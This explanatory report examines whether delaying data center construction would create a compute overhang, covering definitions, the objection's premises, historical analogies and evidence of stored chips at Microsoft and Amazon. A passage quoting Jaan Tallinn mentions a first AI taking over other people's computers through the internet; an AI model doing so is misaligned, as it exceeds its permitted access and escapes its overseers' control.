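# Would delaying data centers create a compute overhang?

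## What is the overhang objection to delaying data centers?

The overhang objection is an argument against slowing the construction of data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which companies train and run AI systems. Some people who worry about advanced AI favor a slowdown because fewer data centers would mean less computing power ("compute") and so slower progress. According to the objection, factories would keep making AI chips during the delay, and the chips would pile up unused because there would be too few data centers to run them. When the delay ended, their owners would switch them on at about the same time, and AI systems would improve more abruptly than if there had been no delay.

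People usually raise the overhang objection in passing. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill for a moratorium on new data centers. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, criticized the plan. One reader commented that building no data centers would slow the most advanced systems but risked a "capabilities overhang", since "when we get more compute we might rapidly get more dangerous systems".

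The commenter did not explain where the extra compute would come from, or why it would come fast. The most concrete answer is stored chips, an idea that arose separately in business commentary. Aroosh Thillainathan (2024), in *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips*, linked hoarded chips to missing data centers two years before the Sanders bill. He worried that the AI boom would fizzle, whereas the overhang objection is about what would happen if all the idle chips were plugged in at once.

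### Chips, racks and gigawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI system. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. A server contains several chips, a rack (a tall metal cabinet with its own power and cooling) holds a stack of servers, and a data center holds rows of racks. The largest data centers often cover several football fields, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

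The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw rather than by floor area, because power limits how many chips they can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. According to Nat Purser's *Pausing isn't policy* in Asterisk, one of the Sanders bill's tests for an "AI data center" is whether a site has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and delivers at least 20 kilowatts to each rack. A 20-megawatt site could power about a thousand such racks if none of the power went to cooling. A gigawatt would supply fifty sites of that size. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a gigawatt would also supply about a million American homes, and nearly six gigawatts of data center capacity came online in 2025.

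Purser lists five things a data center needs: land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips. Putting them together takes years, and the order of the steps matters to the objection. A developer buys or leases land and asks the local authorities for zoning approval and permits. It also asks the utility for a grid connection, which may require new lines, substations or even power plants. Building out the grid normally takes four to seven years, according to Quartz. Contractors put up the building and install the electrical equipment and cooling, and engineers test the whole system (commissioning). The utility then allows the finished site to draw power (energization). The developer now has a powered shell, a building with electricity and cooling but no computers. The chips go in last. Their buyers may have ordered them long before, but can't earn anything from them until they have power.

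Data center projects can be delayed at almost any stage. 10/12 Industry Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* attributes the mounting delays of 2025 to permits, zoning and the search for power. *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site, adds late suppliers, equipment trouble, bad weather and commissioning problems.

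Governments can also delay projects deliberately. A facility delay is any measure that slows the siting, construction, grid connection or powering of data centers without limiting chip production. A moratorium is a facility delay imposed by law for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) describes two very different measures in American states. New York stopped issuing permits for the largest facilities for one year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators in August 2026 to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit. A developer held up by a permit freeze will not have started building when the freeze ends, while one held up by a freeze on grid connections might have most of a building.

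### Three things called "overhang"

In this report, a compute overhang is the gap between the compute AI developers now use and what they could quickly use if some limit disappeared. But people have used the term for at least three situations, which are easy to confuse.

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns the moment when somebody first works out how to build a very powerful AI. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many such systems already exists by the time the software does. One powerful AI would then become many almost immediately, because copying software costs almost nothing. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Computing overhang* describes how better algorithms could lead to the same situation, since a new method might let an AI as versatile as a person run on a small fraction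 of the hardware already available.

This version relies on the fact that training a system takes far more hardware than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 GPUs and that about eight could run it. Whoever owns enough GPUs to train a system can therefore run many copies of it. This version doesn't involve a delay or ban, and AI Impacts has remarked that this use of "overhang" seems less common recently.

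The usage that became dominant comes from debates about pausing AI. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than anyone used before it, and capability rises rapidly until it returns to its old trend. AI Impacts measures this kind of overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. For example, if a cap limits training runs to 10^26 arithmetic operations and a developer could carry out a run of 10^28 as soon as the cap is lifted, the overhang is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

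The objection to delaying data centers depends on something more specific, a stockpile of AI chips that have been made and sold but have no powered place to run. In the thought experiment about a five-year ban, every improvement in chips adds to the overhang, but it would also make chips already in a stockpile slightly more outdated.

These invented round numbers illustrate the stockpile story. Suppose the AI data centers already running draw 20 gigawatts, and factories make enough chips each year to fill another 6 gigawatts of data centers. A two-year delay limits new sites to 2 gigawatts a year, so the surplus chips are stored. Within twelve months of the delay ending, all the stored chips and that year's new ones are installed.

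| End of year | Running with no delay (GW) | Running with the delay (GW) | Chips in storage (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

In the third year, operating capacity grows by 14 gigawatts with the delay, compared with 6 without it, and reaches 38 gigawatts in both cases. Stored chips can bring the total back to where it would have been, but not past that point. The objection is therefore about how fast compute grows, and it doesn't require claiming that the delay would leave the world with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

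### A training pause leaves the chips plugged in

Much of the writing about overhangs concerns a training pause, meaning a ban or cap on large AI training runs. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and on companies' own safety policies, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that lets hardware keep expanding, and warns that the end of the ban might bring "extraordinarily fast progress". This could happen because the machines stay in use during the ban, serving customers and running smaller experiments, and their number can even grow. When the ban ends, a developer can move machines from other work to one giant run without building a new data center.

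During a facility delay, existing data centers keep running, and no rule limits what developers train in them. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable system, also continues. Space for new chips is in short supply. When the delay ends, a developer needs both chips on hand and a building with power to put them in before it can add any computing capacity.

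The political debate blurs the difference between pausing AI development and pausing data center construction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's Senate office calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", although it would stop construction. Purser, who opposes the bill, accurately describes its approach as "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities". An argument about pausing capabilities doesn't automatically apply to regulating buildings.

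AI Impacts treats a cap on training compute as the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang, and says overhang clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive. Delaying data centers could resemble either. If chips keep coming and sit in warehouses, the delay works like a cap, because the stored chips can be used when it ends. If buyers respond to the shortage of sites by ordering fewer chips, the delay works more like a price rise, and there are few stored chips to use when it ends.

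Limiting chip production is a different policy from delaying data centers, and it would leave no stockpile of chips because they would not be made. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for targeting chip factories because they are much harder to hide than data centers.

Some other objections to delaying data centers are easy to confuse with the overhang objection. The LessWrong post on Sanders's plan argues, without relying on overhang, that a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months, that an American moratorium wouldn't slow China, and that the plan could set off a political backlash against AI safety. The blogger Andy Masley raises the problem of displacement. He thinks developers turned away by one county or state mostly build elsewhere, and that the dozen or so campuses where the most advanced training happens have been unaffected. He cites an estimate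 by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours.

These are complaints that a moratorium does too little, and they are hard to reconcile with the fear of a stockpile. If moratoria only move data centers from one state to another, the chips are still used, so the same moratoria can't also leave a large stock of them idle.

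### The premises

Spelled out, the objection is a chain of seven claims.

1. Power and sites are the binding constraint on AI compute. A binding constraint is the input in shortest supply, so that more of it, and only of it, would raise output now. If chips were scarcer than places to put them, a modest slowdown in building would leave few chips idle.

2. Factories keep making chips during the delay, and somebody keeps buying and storing them. This takes buyers who will pay now for machines that they can't use until later.

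3. The stored chips keep their value. Each new generation delivers more performance per watt, meaning more computation for each unit of electrical power. For the stockpile to matter, an older chip has to be worth plugging in when the power finally arrives, even though a newer one could take its place.

4. The delay ends suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways in which a limit on training could do so, and they fit moratoria just as well: a fixed term runs out, a condition comes true, a government changes its mind, or a court strikes the measure down. If the limit loosened a little each year, the chips would come out a little each year as well.

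5. Owners can switch the chips on quickly. For this they need powered shells, or sites that are close to it. The LessWrong post on the Sanders plan suggests one way to get there, predicting that companies would put some of their money during a freeze into energy infrastructure, so as to be ready when construction resumes.

6. AI capability then jumps. This is a claim about catch-up, the degree to which progress after a delay returns to where it would have been without the delay. AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, developers who start again leap back to the curve they would have been on. In the other they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so that a two-year pause leaves them two years behind for good. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two, and the objection needs it to lie near the leap.

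7. The jump is worse than steady progress that came earlier would have been. AI Impacts poses the comparison starkly: two years' worth of progress spread over two years, against two years of nothing followed by all of it in an instant.

All seven have to hold for the argument to work as its proponents intend, but nearly all of them can be partly true. Chips might keep part of their value, and owners might switch on some of them in the first year and the rest in the next. The effects of these shortfalls multiply. The table assumed 8 gigawatts of stored chips. Suppose instead that buyers' caution had halved that to 4, that age had cut the chips' value by 30 percent, leaving the equivalent of 2.8, and that only half of this could be installed in powered shells within a year. The release would then add 1.4 gigawatts rather than 8 in the year after the delay, on top of the ordinary 6. These numbers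 are as invented as the ones in the table, but they show why the size of each effect matters as much as its existence.

### Net harm, or just less help

People who raise the overhang objection can mean two quite different things by it.

The strong conclusion is that a delay does net harm, leaving the world less safe than if the data centers had been built on schedule. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists, among the ways restraint could backfire, overhangs that end up harming "a civilization that hasn't adapted to built-up AI progress". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, and on the whole he wants societies to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it. The strong conclusion requires every premise of the argument to hold to a substantial degree. It also requires the damage from the jump to outweigh the benefits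 of the delay, such as safety research, new laws, or more time to get used to existing systems.

The weak conclusion is that a delay helps less than it seems to. A two-year moratorium gains less than two years if the chips catch up in the third. In the table, the delayed world is 4 gigawatts behind after one year, 8 behind after two, and level again after three, so the gap is temporary. The weak conclusion holds even if the jump is small or harmless, since a slow and partial catch-up also reduces the time gained. A person can accept it and still support the delay for its smaller benefit.

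So evidence can refute one conclusion without refuting the other. If a delay produced a modest stockpile that came back into use over several years, some of the lost progress would return, but it would be hard to argue that the overhang made the delay a net harm.

The commenter under the LessWrong post made a weaker version of the objection, describing a risk. They said a pause of this kind works only if people use it for safety work and doubted that people would, but were still "in favor of doing something".

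## How strong is the overhang argument against pausing AI in general?

The overhang argument is older than any serious proposal to pause AI. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich about what would happen if advanced AI came late. Their *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) responds to a then-popular forecast that computers would soon match the processing power of a human brain and that software as capable as a person would follow within two decades.

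Sandberg summarized the talk on his blog the next day, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). A "singularity" here is a period in which AI systems improve so fast that people can't keep up. He wrote that a lot depends on how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level AI works. If hardware was the obstacle, there will be very little to spare, because the first such AI will need nearly every machine its builders can afford. After that it can grow only as fast as new machines arrive. If software was the obstacle, the result is the oldest kind of overhang. There will already be enough hardware to run many copies of the AI at once, or much faster ones, so a late arrival would probably be abrupt.

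The original overhang argument doesn't involve a pause. The gap opens because programmers are stuck while chips keep improving. Sandberg suggested slowing Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, as one possible way to prevent an overhang, though he doubted anyone would want to.

*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a similar argument from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. He warned that each year without a working AI algorithm was adding to "a massive hardware overhang". He also pointed out that the first AI could take over other people's computers through the internet.

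Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited compute overhang as a reason to hurry toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 24, 2023), he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the "takeoff" from the first AGI to far more powerful successors to be slow. One reason was that an early AGI was more likely to have a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Altman wanted a slow takeoff because it would leave more time to solve safety problems and to adapt.

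That phrase is all Altman said about overhang, and readers weren't sure what he meant by it. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader objected that companies in 2023 could still spend far more on training than they were spending, so the overhang would surely be large if AGI came soon. Another reader thought Altman was imagining that everyone quit working on AGI for ten years, during which chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "ten years away" can mean ten years of steady work or ten years of no work followed by a quick build, and that Altman's wording didn't distinguish them. Of these two meanings, only the second resembles a pause.

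### Sixteen times in ten years

Later in 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose put a number on the argument. She opposed a pause for several reasons, including that safety researchers could only test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4. Her hardware argument starts from the premise that governments would find it much harder to stop chip research than large training runs, because GPUs have many uses besides AI. Most proposals for a pause didn't try to stop chip research.

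Chips would therefore keep improving. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of GPU computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and Belrose feared a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in capability. She thought lifting the pause in stages would help but wouldn't solve the problem, since the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than if there had been no pause. She also doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule.

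The arithmetic is right, but ten years is a long pause. At the same rate, chips get 1.3 times better in one year, 1.7 times better in two and 2.3 times better in three. A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, said that the largest training runs had been growing threefold a year. At that pace, a factor of 16 equals about two and a half years of normal growth, and a factor of 2.3 equals about nine months. By this measure, each year of a pause adds around three months' worth of compute growth to the overhang.

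Some of that growth would happen during the pause. Belrose pointed out that existing models would get stronger as hardware got cheaper, because they could try and check more ideas before answering. She meant this as another problem with pausing, and it is one for anyone who wants capability to stand still. But progress during a pause makes the jump at the end smaller.

A short pause gives a frightening number only if you add other kinds of progress. The same commenter did this for a three-year pause. They assumed three new generations of GPU, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. Algorithms had historically improved at least as fast as hardware, so they multiplied by another 64 to get 4,096. Finally, they assumed that the biggest companies would be willing to spend twice as much each year, which multiplies the total by 8, to about 32,000.

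Belrose's doubling time gives a 2.3-fold hardware gain over the same three years, compared with the commenter's 64-fold gain. The commenter compared two Nvidia gaming cards released about two years apart and assumed a gain of that size every year. The other factors are even weaker. Developers can use better algorithms on smaller runs during a pause on large ones, and a growing willingness to spend money adds no computing power until it has turned into actual chips. Most of the 32,000-fold gain would also have happened over the same three years without a pause. The overhang argument depends on how much of it would arrive in a rush.

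However, the commenter was right about the kind of pause governments are likely to adopt, which would probably cap the biggest training runs and let everything else continue. Another reader guessed that such a cap would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place, because they expected hardware and algorithms to improve almost as much as they would without it. The post's prediction that investment in chips, research and staff would all fall during a pause is much more plausible for a complete halt to AI research than for a cap on a few giant runs.

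### Catching up or carrying on

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, argues that a limit on training would cause rapid progress later only if two conditions are met. The limit has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Developers then have to be able to catch up most of the way to where they would have been without the limit.

If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the second condition doesn't matter, because developers would never get the chance to leap ahead even if they were able to. Stein-Perlman advised governments to think about how a limit would end before imposing it, and to consider one that rises over time or is replaced by safety tests on large runs.

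In his two simplified models, which are the extremes of the second condition, developers either catch up fully or resume progress at the old rate. If they regain a share c of the progress lost in a pause of T years, they end up (1 − c) × T years behind. For example, if they regain half the progress lost in a two-year pause, they end up one year behind.

The choice between the models also affects how much a company would lose by pausing alone. A leading developer that can catch up afterwards loses its lead only temporarily, while one that can only resume where it left off loses it permanently. So people who say that a pause would create a large overhang can't easily also claim that any company pausing alone would fall permanently behind.

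Stein-Perlman offered some ways to judge where the truth lies between the extremes. One is to ask how much worse than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with as much compute. If it would have been only a little worse, progress depends mostly on compute, and developers who suddenly get more of it will make large, rapid gains. If it would have been much worse, developers also need the methods and know-how that people pick up along the way. He expected practice to matter, since a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 the year before.

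Stein-Perlman also listed feedback loops that a pause on better AI systems would interrupt. Better systems speed up research and bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. They also attract investors and talented staff, and their users generate data. Developers would therefore come out of a pause with less than they would otherwise have had. Alarming new abilities might instead slow progress by provoking people into restricting AI, but he judged that on balance these loops speed it up. He concluded that full catch-up was even less realistic than it looked.

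A delay can do net harm even if AI progress only partly catches up afterwards. A participant in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quoted a rule of thumb from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Christiano was discussing whether to speed AI up, but the same calculation works in reverse for slowing it down. Suppose a delay gains one year now but loses half a year later, when dangerous systems are close. If a year then is worth twice as much for safety work as a year now, the delay has no net benefit. More generally, a delay does net harm if c (the fraction of the gained time that is lost later) multiplied by the relative value of later time is more than 1. If c is one quarter, later years would have to be more than four times as valuable for the delay to do net harm.

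Christiano thought later time was much more valuable. He believed AI progress had been good on balance until around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and bad since then. So he accepted the logic of overhang but still didn't think speeding up was a good idea in 2023.

### A search through other technologies

Stein-Perlman wrote that the best evidence about c would be a technology that depended on a growing input, as AI depends on compute, and was paused by an outside event. He doubted that a great example existed. Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for one.

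Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections of data. AI Impacts' own Discontinuous Progress Investigation contains 21 case studies, most of which chart record performances. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which chart a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He searched for a clear trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth that returned to the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked the history behind it. He counted it as a precedent only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the burst came from better inputs. He also considered things that governments had banned and then fully legalized.

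The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939 and then stalled. Somebody broke it in 1947, but significant progress didn't resume until 1963, and for two years that progress was extremely fast. The explanation fits the overhang story well. The Second World War diverted industry away from racing cars, while engineers went on improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time.

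Even the land speed record is an imperfect example. It didn't quite return to the trend line Heninger drew through the years 1920 to 1940, and another pause followed the burst. Land speed racing is also a hobby, in which the most expensive cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspected that if the record had mattered more, someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner and the growth would have been smoother.

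Optical cables gave him the best-looking graph, with a pause followed by a lasting return to the old trend. But nothing outside the industry had caused the pause. Cables improve in generations, and most new generations needed one big design change. The step from the third to the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern, with slow growth as each design reached its limits and fast growth when physicists invented another. Technical problems caused the slowdowns in both cases, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a government stops work that was still progressing.

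Prohibition is a relevant comparison because a legal ban caused the pause. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry became much more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol. If overhang were common, alcohol should have become suddenly cheaper after repeal. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost figures from before and after, partly because the government had changed how it reported prices. He did find estimates that people drank less after Prohibition than before it. This doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, but it doesn't rule one out, since people drink less for many reasons and repeal came during the Great Depression.

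He also used nuclear power as an example of how people think about subjects other than AI. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that loosening the rules might cut costs by a factor of 10. If they believed in overhang, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and predict a cut by a factor of about a million.

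Heninger concluded that overhang is plausible enough to worry about but shouldn't be the default expectation. He thought AI progress was more likely to resume at its old speed or slower after a ban, partly because governments seldom lift bans completely, chipmakers would invest less if their AI customers stopped growing, and investors and talented people would leave for other fields. He thought the investors might return quickly and the talented people more slowly.

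The liveliest objection in the comments was about warships. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the great powers' battleships from 1922 until it lapsed in 1936, and the United States was soon building on an enormous scale. One commenter calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers to 61.2, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3. Naval aircraft had improved greatly while the navy was building few ships, so the new carriers were also far more dangerous than older ones would have been.

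Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies, and they seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of 10. He also doubted that they measured technology, because the size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country wants to spend on it. Another commenter made the same point about the carriers, arguing that the United States built so many because it was at war with Japan, and would have built far fewer if there had been neither treaties nor war. I find this reply convincing about the treaties, but a pause in AI might end because of an arms race, which would bring a surge in spending with it.

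Other readers thought Heninger had looked for overhangs in the wrong place. One said the history of AI itself was full of small overhangs, in which researchers got better hardware and quickly broke records with it. The World Wide Web is another case of fast growth from existing inputs. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), it spread so quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many of them connected to modems or networks. But nobody had banned the web beforehand, so it supports Sandberg's story about late software better than it supports a prediction about pauses.

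Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is also less decisive than it sounds, because a graph of a technology that nobody interrupted can't show what happens after an interruption. The relevant graphs show interruptions that had an outside cause and a clear end, and during which an input kept improving. Heninger discusses only a handful that come close to meeting these conditions. His search is good evidence that dramatic catch-up is uncommon in the history of technology, but it provides little evidence about how large c would be for AI.

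### The case for hurrying

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would be suicidal. They answer the version of the overhang argument that favors speed in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As they describe that argument, if developers always push ahead as fast as they can, the smartest AI will always need a large share of the world's computers, so no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of AIs that smart.

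They doubt that this would keep things gradual. An AI that needs much of the world's compute might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could soon let the world run a thousand smarter AIs. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. And if training takes all the hardware, that hardware can run copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

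This is a strong reply to Altman, because it means hurrying can't get rid of the overhang. It is weaker against Belrose, who could say that a pause makes an existing overhang bigger. But if better software could already get a thousand times more out of today's hardware, an extra factor of 2.3 from a three-year pause is hardly the main danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call the argument practically a non sequitur. They think the unsolved problem is how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve it. Belrose would disagree, since she thinks alignment research depends on working with capable models. That dispute is about how safety research makes progress, so facts about hardware can't settle it.

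Altman argued for speed because it would reduce the compute overhang, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares say this showed that his argument was a hollow excuse. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made the same charge earlier, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. Altman could answer that chips which go straight into service leave no gap between what developers use and what they could use. But his essay was about takeoff, which is faster when more hardware exists at the time AGI arrives. Building more hardware sooner therefore has the same effect as waiting. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong.

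A related complaint on LessWrong is that the AI boom has sped up chip manufacturing, so rushing ahead creates the hardware it was supposed to get ahead of. Another complaint, from one commenter, is that opponents of a pause bring up overhang as though it settled the matter, when they should use it to check the numbers in a particular proposal. The same commenter also blamed supporters of a pause, because they often have no proposal specific enough to check.

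*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the direct effect of a pause is to slow AI down and overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger ought to show it. Suppose that without a pause the most dangerous stretch of progress would last a couple of years. For the pause to take much of that time away from safety researchers, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The post considers this unlikely because some steps in AI development have to follow others.

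### When the delay stops buildings

The general argument still has modest force. If companies keep installing better machines during a long training pause, and the pause ends suddenly, they can soon train a much larger model than anyone has trained before. It is uncertain how much more capable that model would be, and nobody in this debate has shown that capability would fully keep pace with the increase in size.

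Delaying data centers differs from pausing training because the extra compute isn't already running when the delay ends, and a company may have to finish a building first. The American carrier fleet is a useful comparison, whatever it shows about treaties, because it took years to build even during a war.

Belrose's factor of 16 doesn't apply to a facility delay either. It describes chips that companies buy at the end of the pause, and chips stored in a warehouse for two years don't get faster. New chips will be better, but companies can also use them to replace older chips in existing data centers during the delay, in which case part of the improvement arrives gradually before the delay ends.

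In one respect, though, the overhang argument is stronger for a facility delay than for a training pause. Most of Stein-Perlman's reasons for doubting full catch-up assume that a pause interrupts companies' work, so they miss the practice, revenue and recruits that better models would have brought. When only construction slows down, that work continues, though with less compute than the companies wanted, so they should know how to use the new buildings once they open. So c might be higher than after a ban on large runs, even if there is less compute to release and it takes longer to install.

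The same feature removes one of Belrose's objections, since safety researchers would not be stuck with old models. A facility delay also reduces, for as long as it lasts, the kind of overhang that Sandberg and Shulman were worried about in 2010. If somebody finds a much better algorithm during the delay, there will be fewer powered machines to run it on than there would have been otherwise.

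## Is electricity the limit, and are chips already waiting for it?

The first premise of the overhang objection is that sites with power for AI chips are scarcer than the chips. Suppose a company owns chips that would draw 6 gigawatts, but its sites can supply only 5. It runs 5 gigawatts' worth of chips and stores the rest. If its sites could supply 8 gigawatts, it would run all its chips and have 2 gigawatts of spare capacity. A delay that takes away 1 gigawatt of site capacity would put another gigawatt of chips into storage in the first case, but all the chips would still run in the second.

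Some of the largest buyers of AI chips say they are short of power, and at least one keeps chips in warehouses. But chips and the memory that goes into them are also scarce.

### How to tell which input is short

Uninstalled chips suggest a shortage of data center sites, and finished, powered buildings standing empty suggest a shortage of chips, but both signs can mislead. Some chips are always in transit or waiting for engineers to connect them, so a warehouse holding a few weeks' deliveries is normal. Chips can also pile up when they are scarce, because buyers who fear missing out take delivery whenever the seller offers it.

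Chip rents alone don't show whether chips or electricity are in short supply. Second Thoughts reported in spring 2026 that rents for the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip, had begun to rise sharply after a long decline, because customers wanted every available chip, old or new. But the rent also covers electricity, cooling and space in a building, so it would rise in the same way if warehouses were full of new chips that nobody could plug in. The price of memory is more informative, because memory is part of the chip, not the building.

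Delivery times can also mislead, because chips can be the binding constraint even when data centers take longer to build. In one account by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, buyers waited tens of weeks for H100s, while a new data center typically took one to two years. A developer who started building two years ago but ordered chips last month would still be waiting for the chips.

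Another clue is that Amazon and Google don't seem to be unplugging old machines to free electricity for new ones. An owner can do this when power is short and new chips are plentiful, because new machines do more with the same electricity. According to ServerNews' *AWS*, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google's Amin Vahdat had said the year before that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully busy and that it was turning some customers away.

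This could mean that new chips are scarce, but ServerNews points out that both men had a reason to reassure investors that AI chips last, and that some customers need a numerical precision that newer chips don't offer. New racks also can't simply be installed in halls designed for older ones. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs liquid cooling and up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, while a standard rack in a traditional data center needs 25 to 40 kilowatts, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company can therefore run out of places for new racks while its old ones keep working. People who speak of a "power shortage" often mean a shortage of places that can deliver a lot of electricity and cooling to one spot.

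### The chips Microsoft couldn't plug in

The most quoted evidence for a power shortage comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast with Sam Altman in late 2025. The host asked about a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a compute surplus in the next two or three years. Nadella answered that his biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings fast enough near a power supply.

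In the fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, Nadella says that a company that can't build fast enough "may" end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Headlines presented this as an admission that he already had such chips. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* removes most of the doubt, because it quotes him continuing "in fact, that is my problem today" and explaining that he lacks "warm shells", his name for powered shells. He didn't give a number, so "a bunch" could be a few weeks' deliveries or a year's.

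Ed Zitron, a technology writer and fierce critic of the AI boom, concludes in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that most of the boom's GPUs are sitting in inventory. He and the Guardian, relying on a source who knew about Microsoft's hardware, found about 2.2 million chips, which Zitron calculates would cost around $50 billion and need about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity, of which only about 2 were for AI chips.

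That doesn't follow from these figures. They are good evidence of how much AI hardware Microsoft runs, but not of how much it has in storage. Zitron also couldn't verify whether the 2.2 million chips were all of Microsoft's GPUs or left out a separate allocation for OpenAI. The other 10 gigawatts may power ordinary servers, which Microsoft says newer AI tools need in growing numbers. The Guardian asked whether a shortage of chips was holding Microsoft back, which is nearly the opposite of Nadella's complaint ten months earlier.

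### Amazon's warehouses

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails from August, in which AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity to run them, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses. At least one team saw no clear way to move incoming racks into data centers.

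The industry calls such chips "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *Explained*, uses the term for any GPU that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use, whether because of a lack of power, an unfinished building or a badly designed system.

Amazon denied lacking an overall plan for the racks, and a spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will go. IBTimes UK cautions that the report doesn't establish that all the incoming systems are idle. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that the $5 billion and $3 billion figures are for deliveries Amazon expected. There is no public figure for how many racks are in storage or how long they stay there.

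Part of the change may be in who owns the racks while they wait. AWS used to take ownership only when a finished rack reached a data center, but under a new process called Early Rack Receipt it does so earlier in the supply chain, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon now bears the expense of holding racks that suppliers would once have held, so its stock of racks would grow even if they waited no longer than before.

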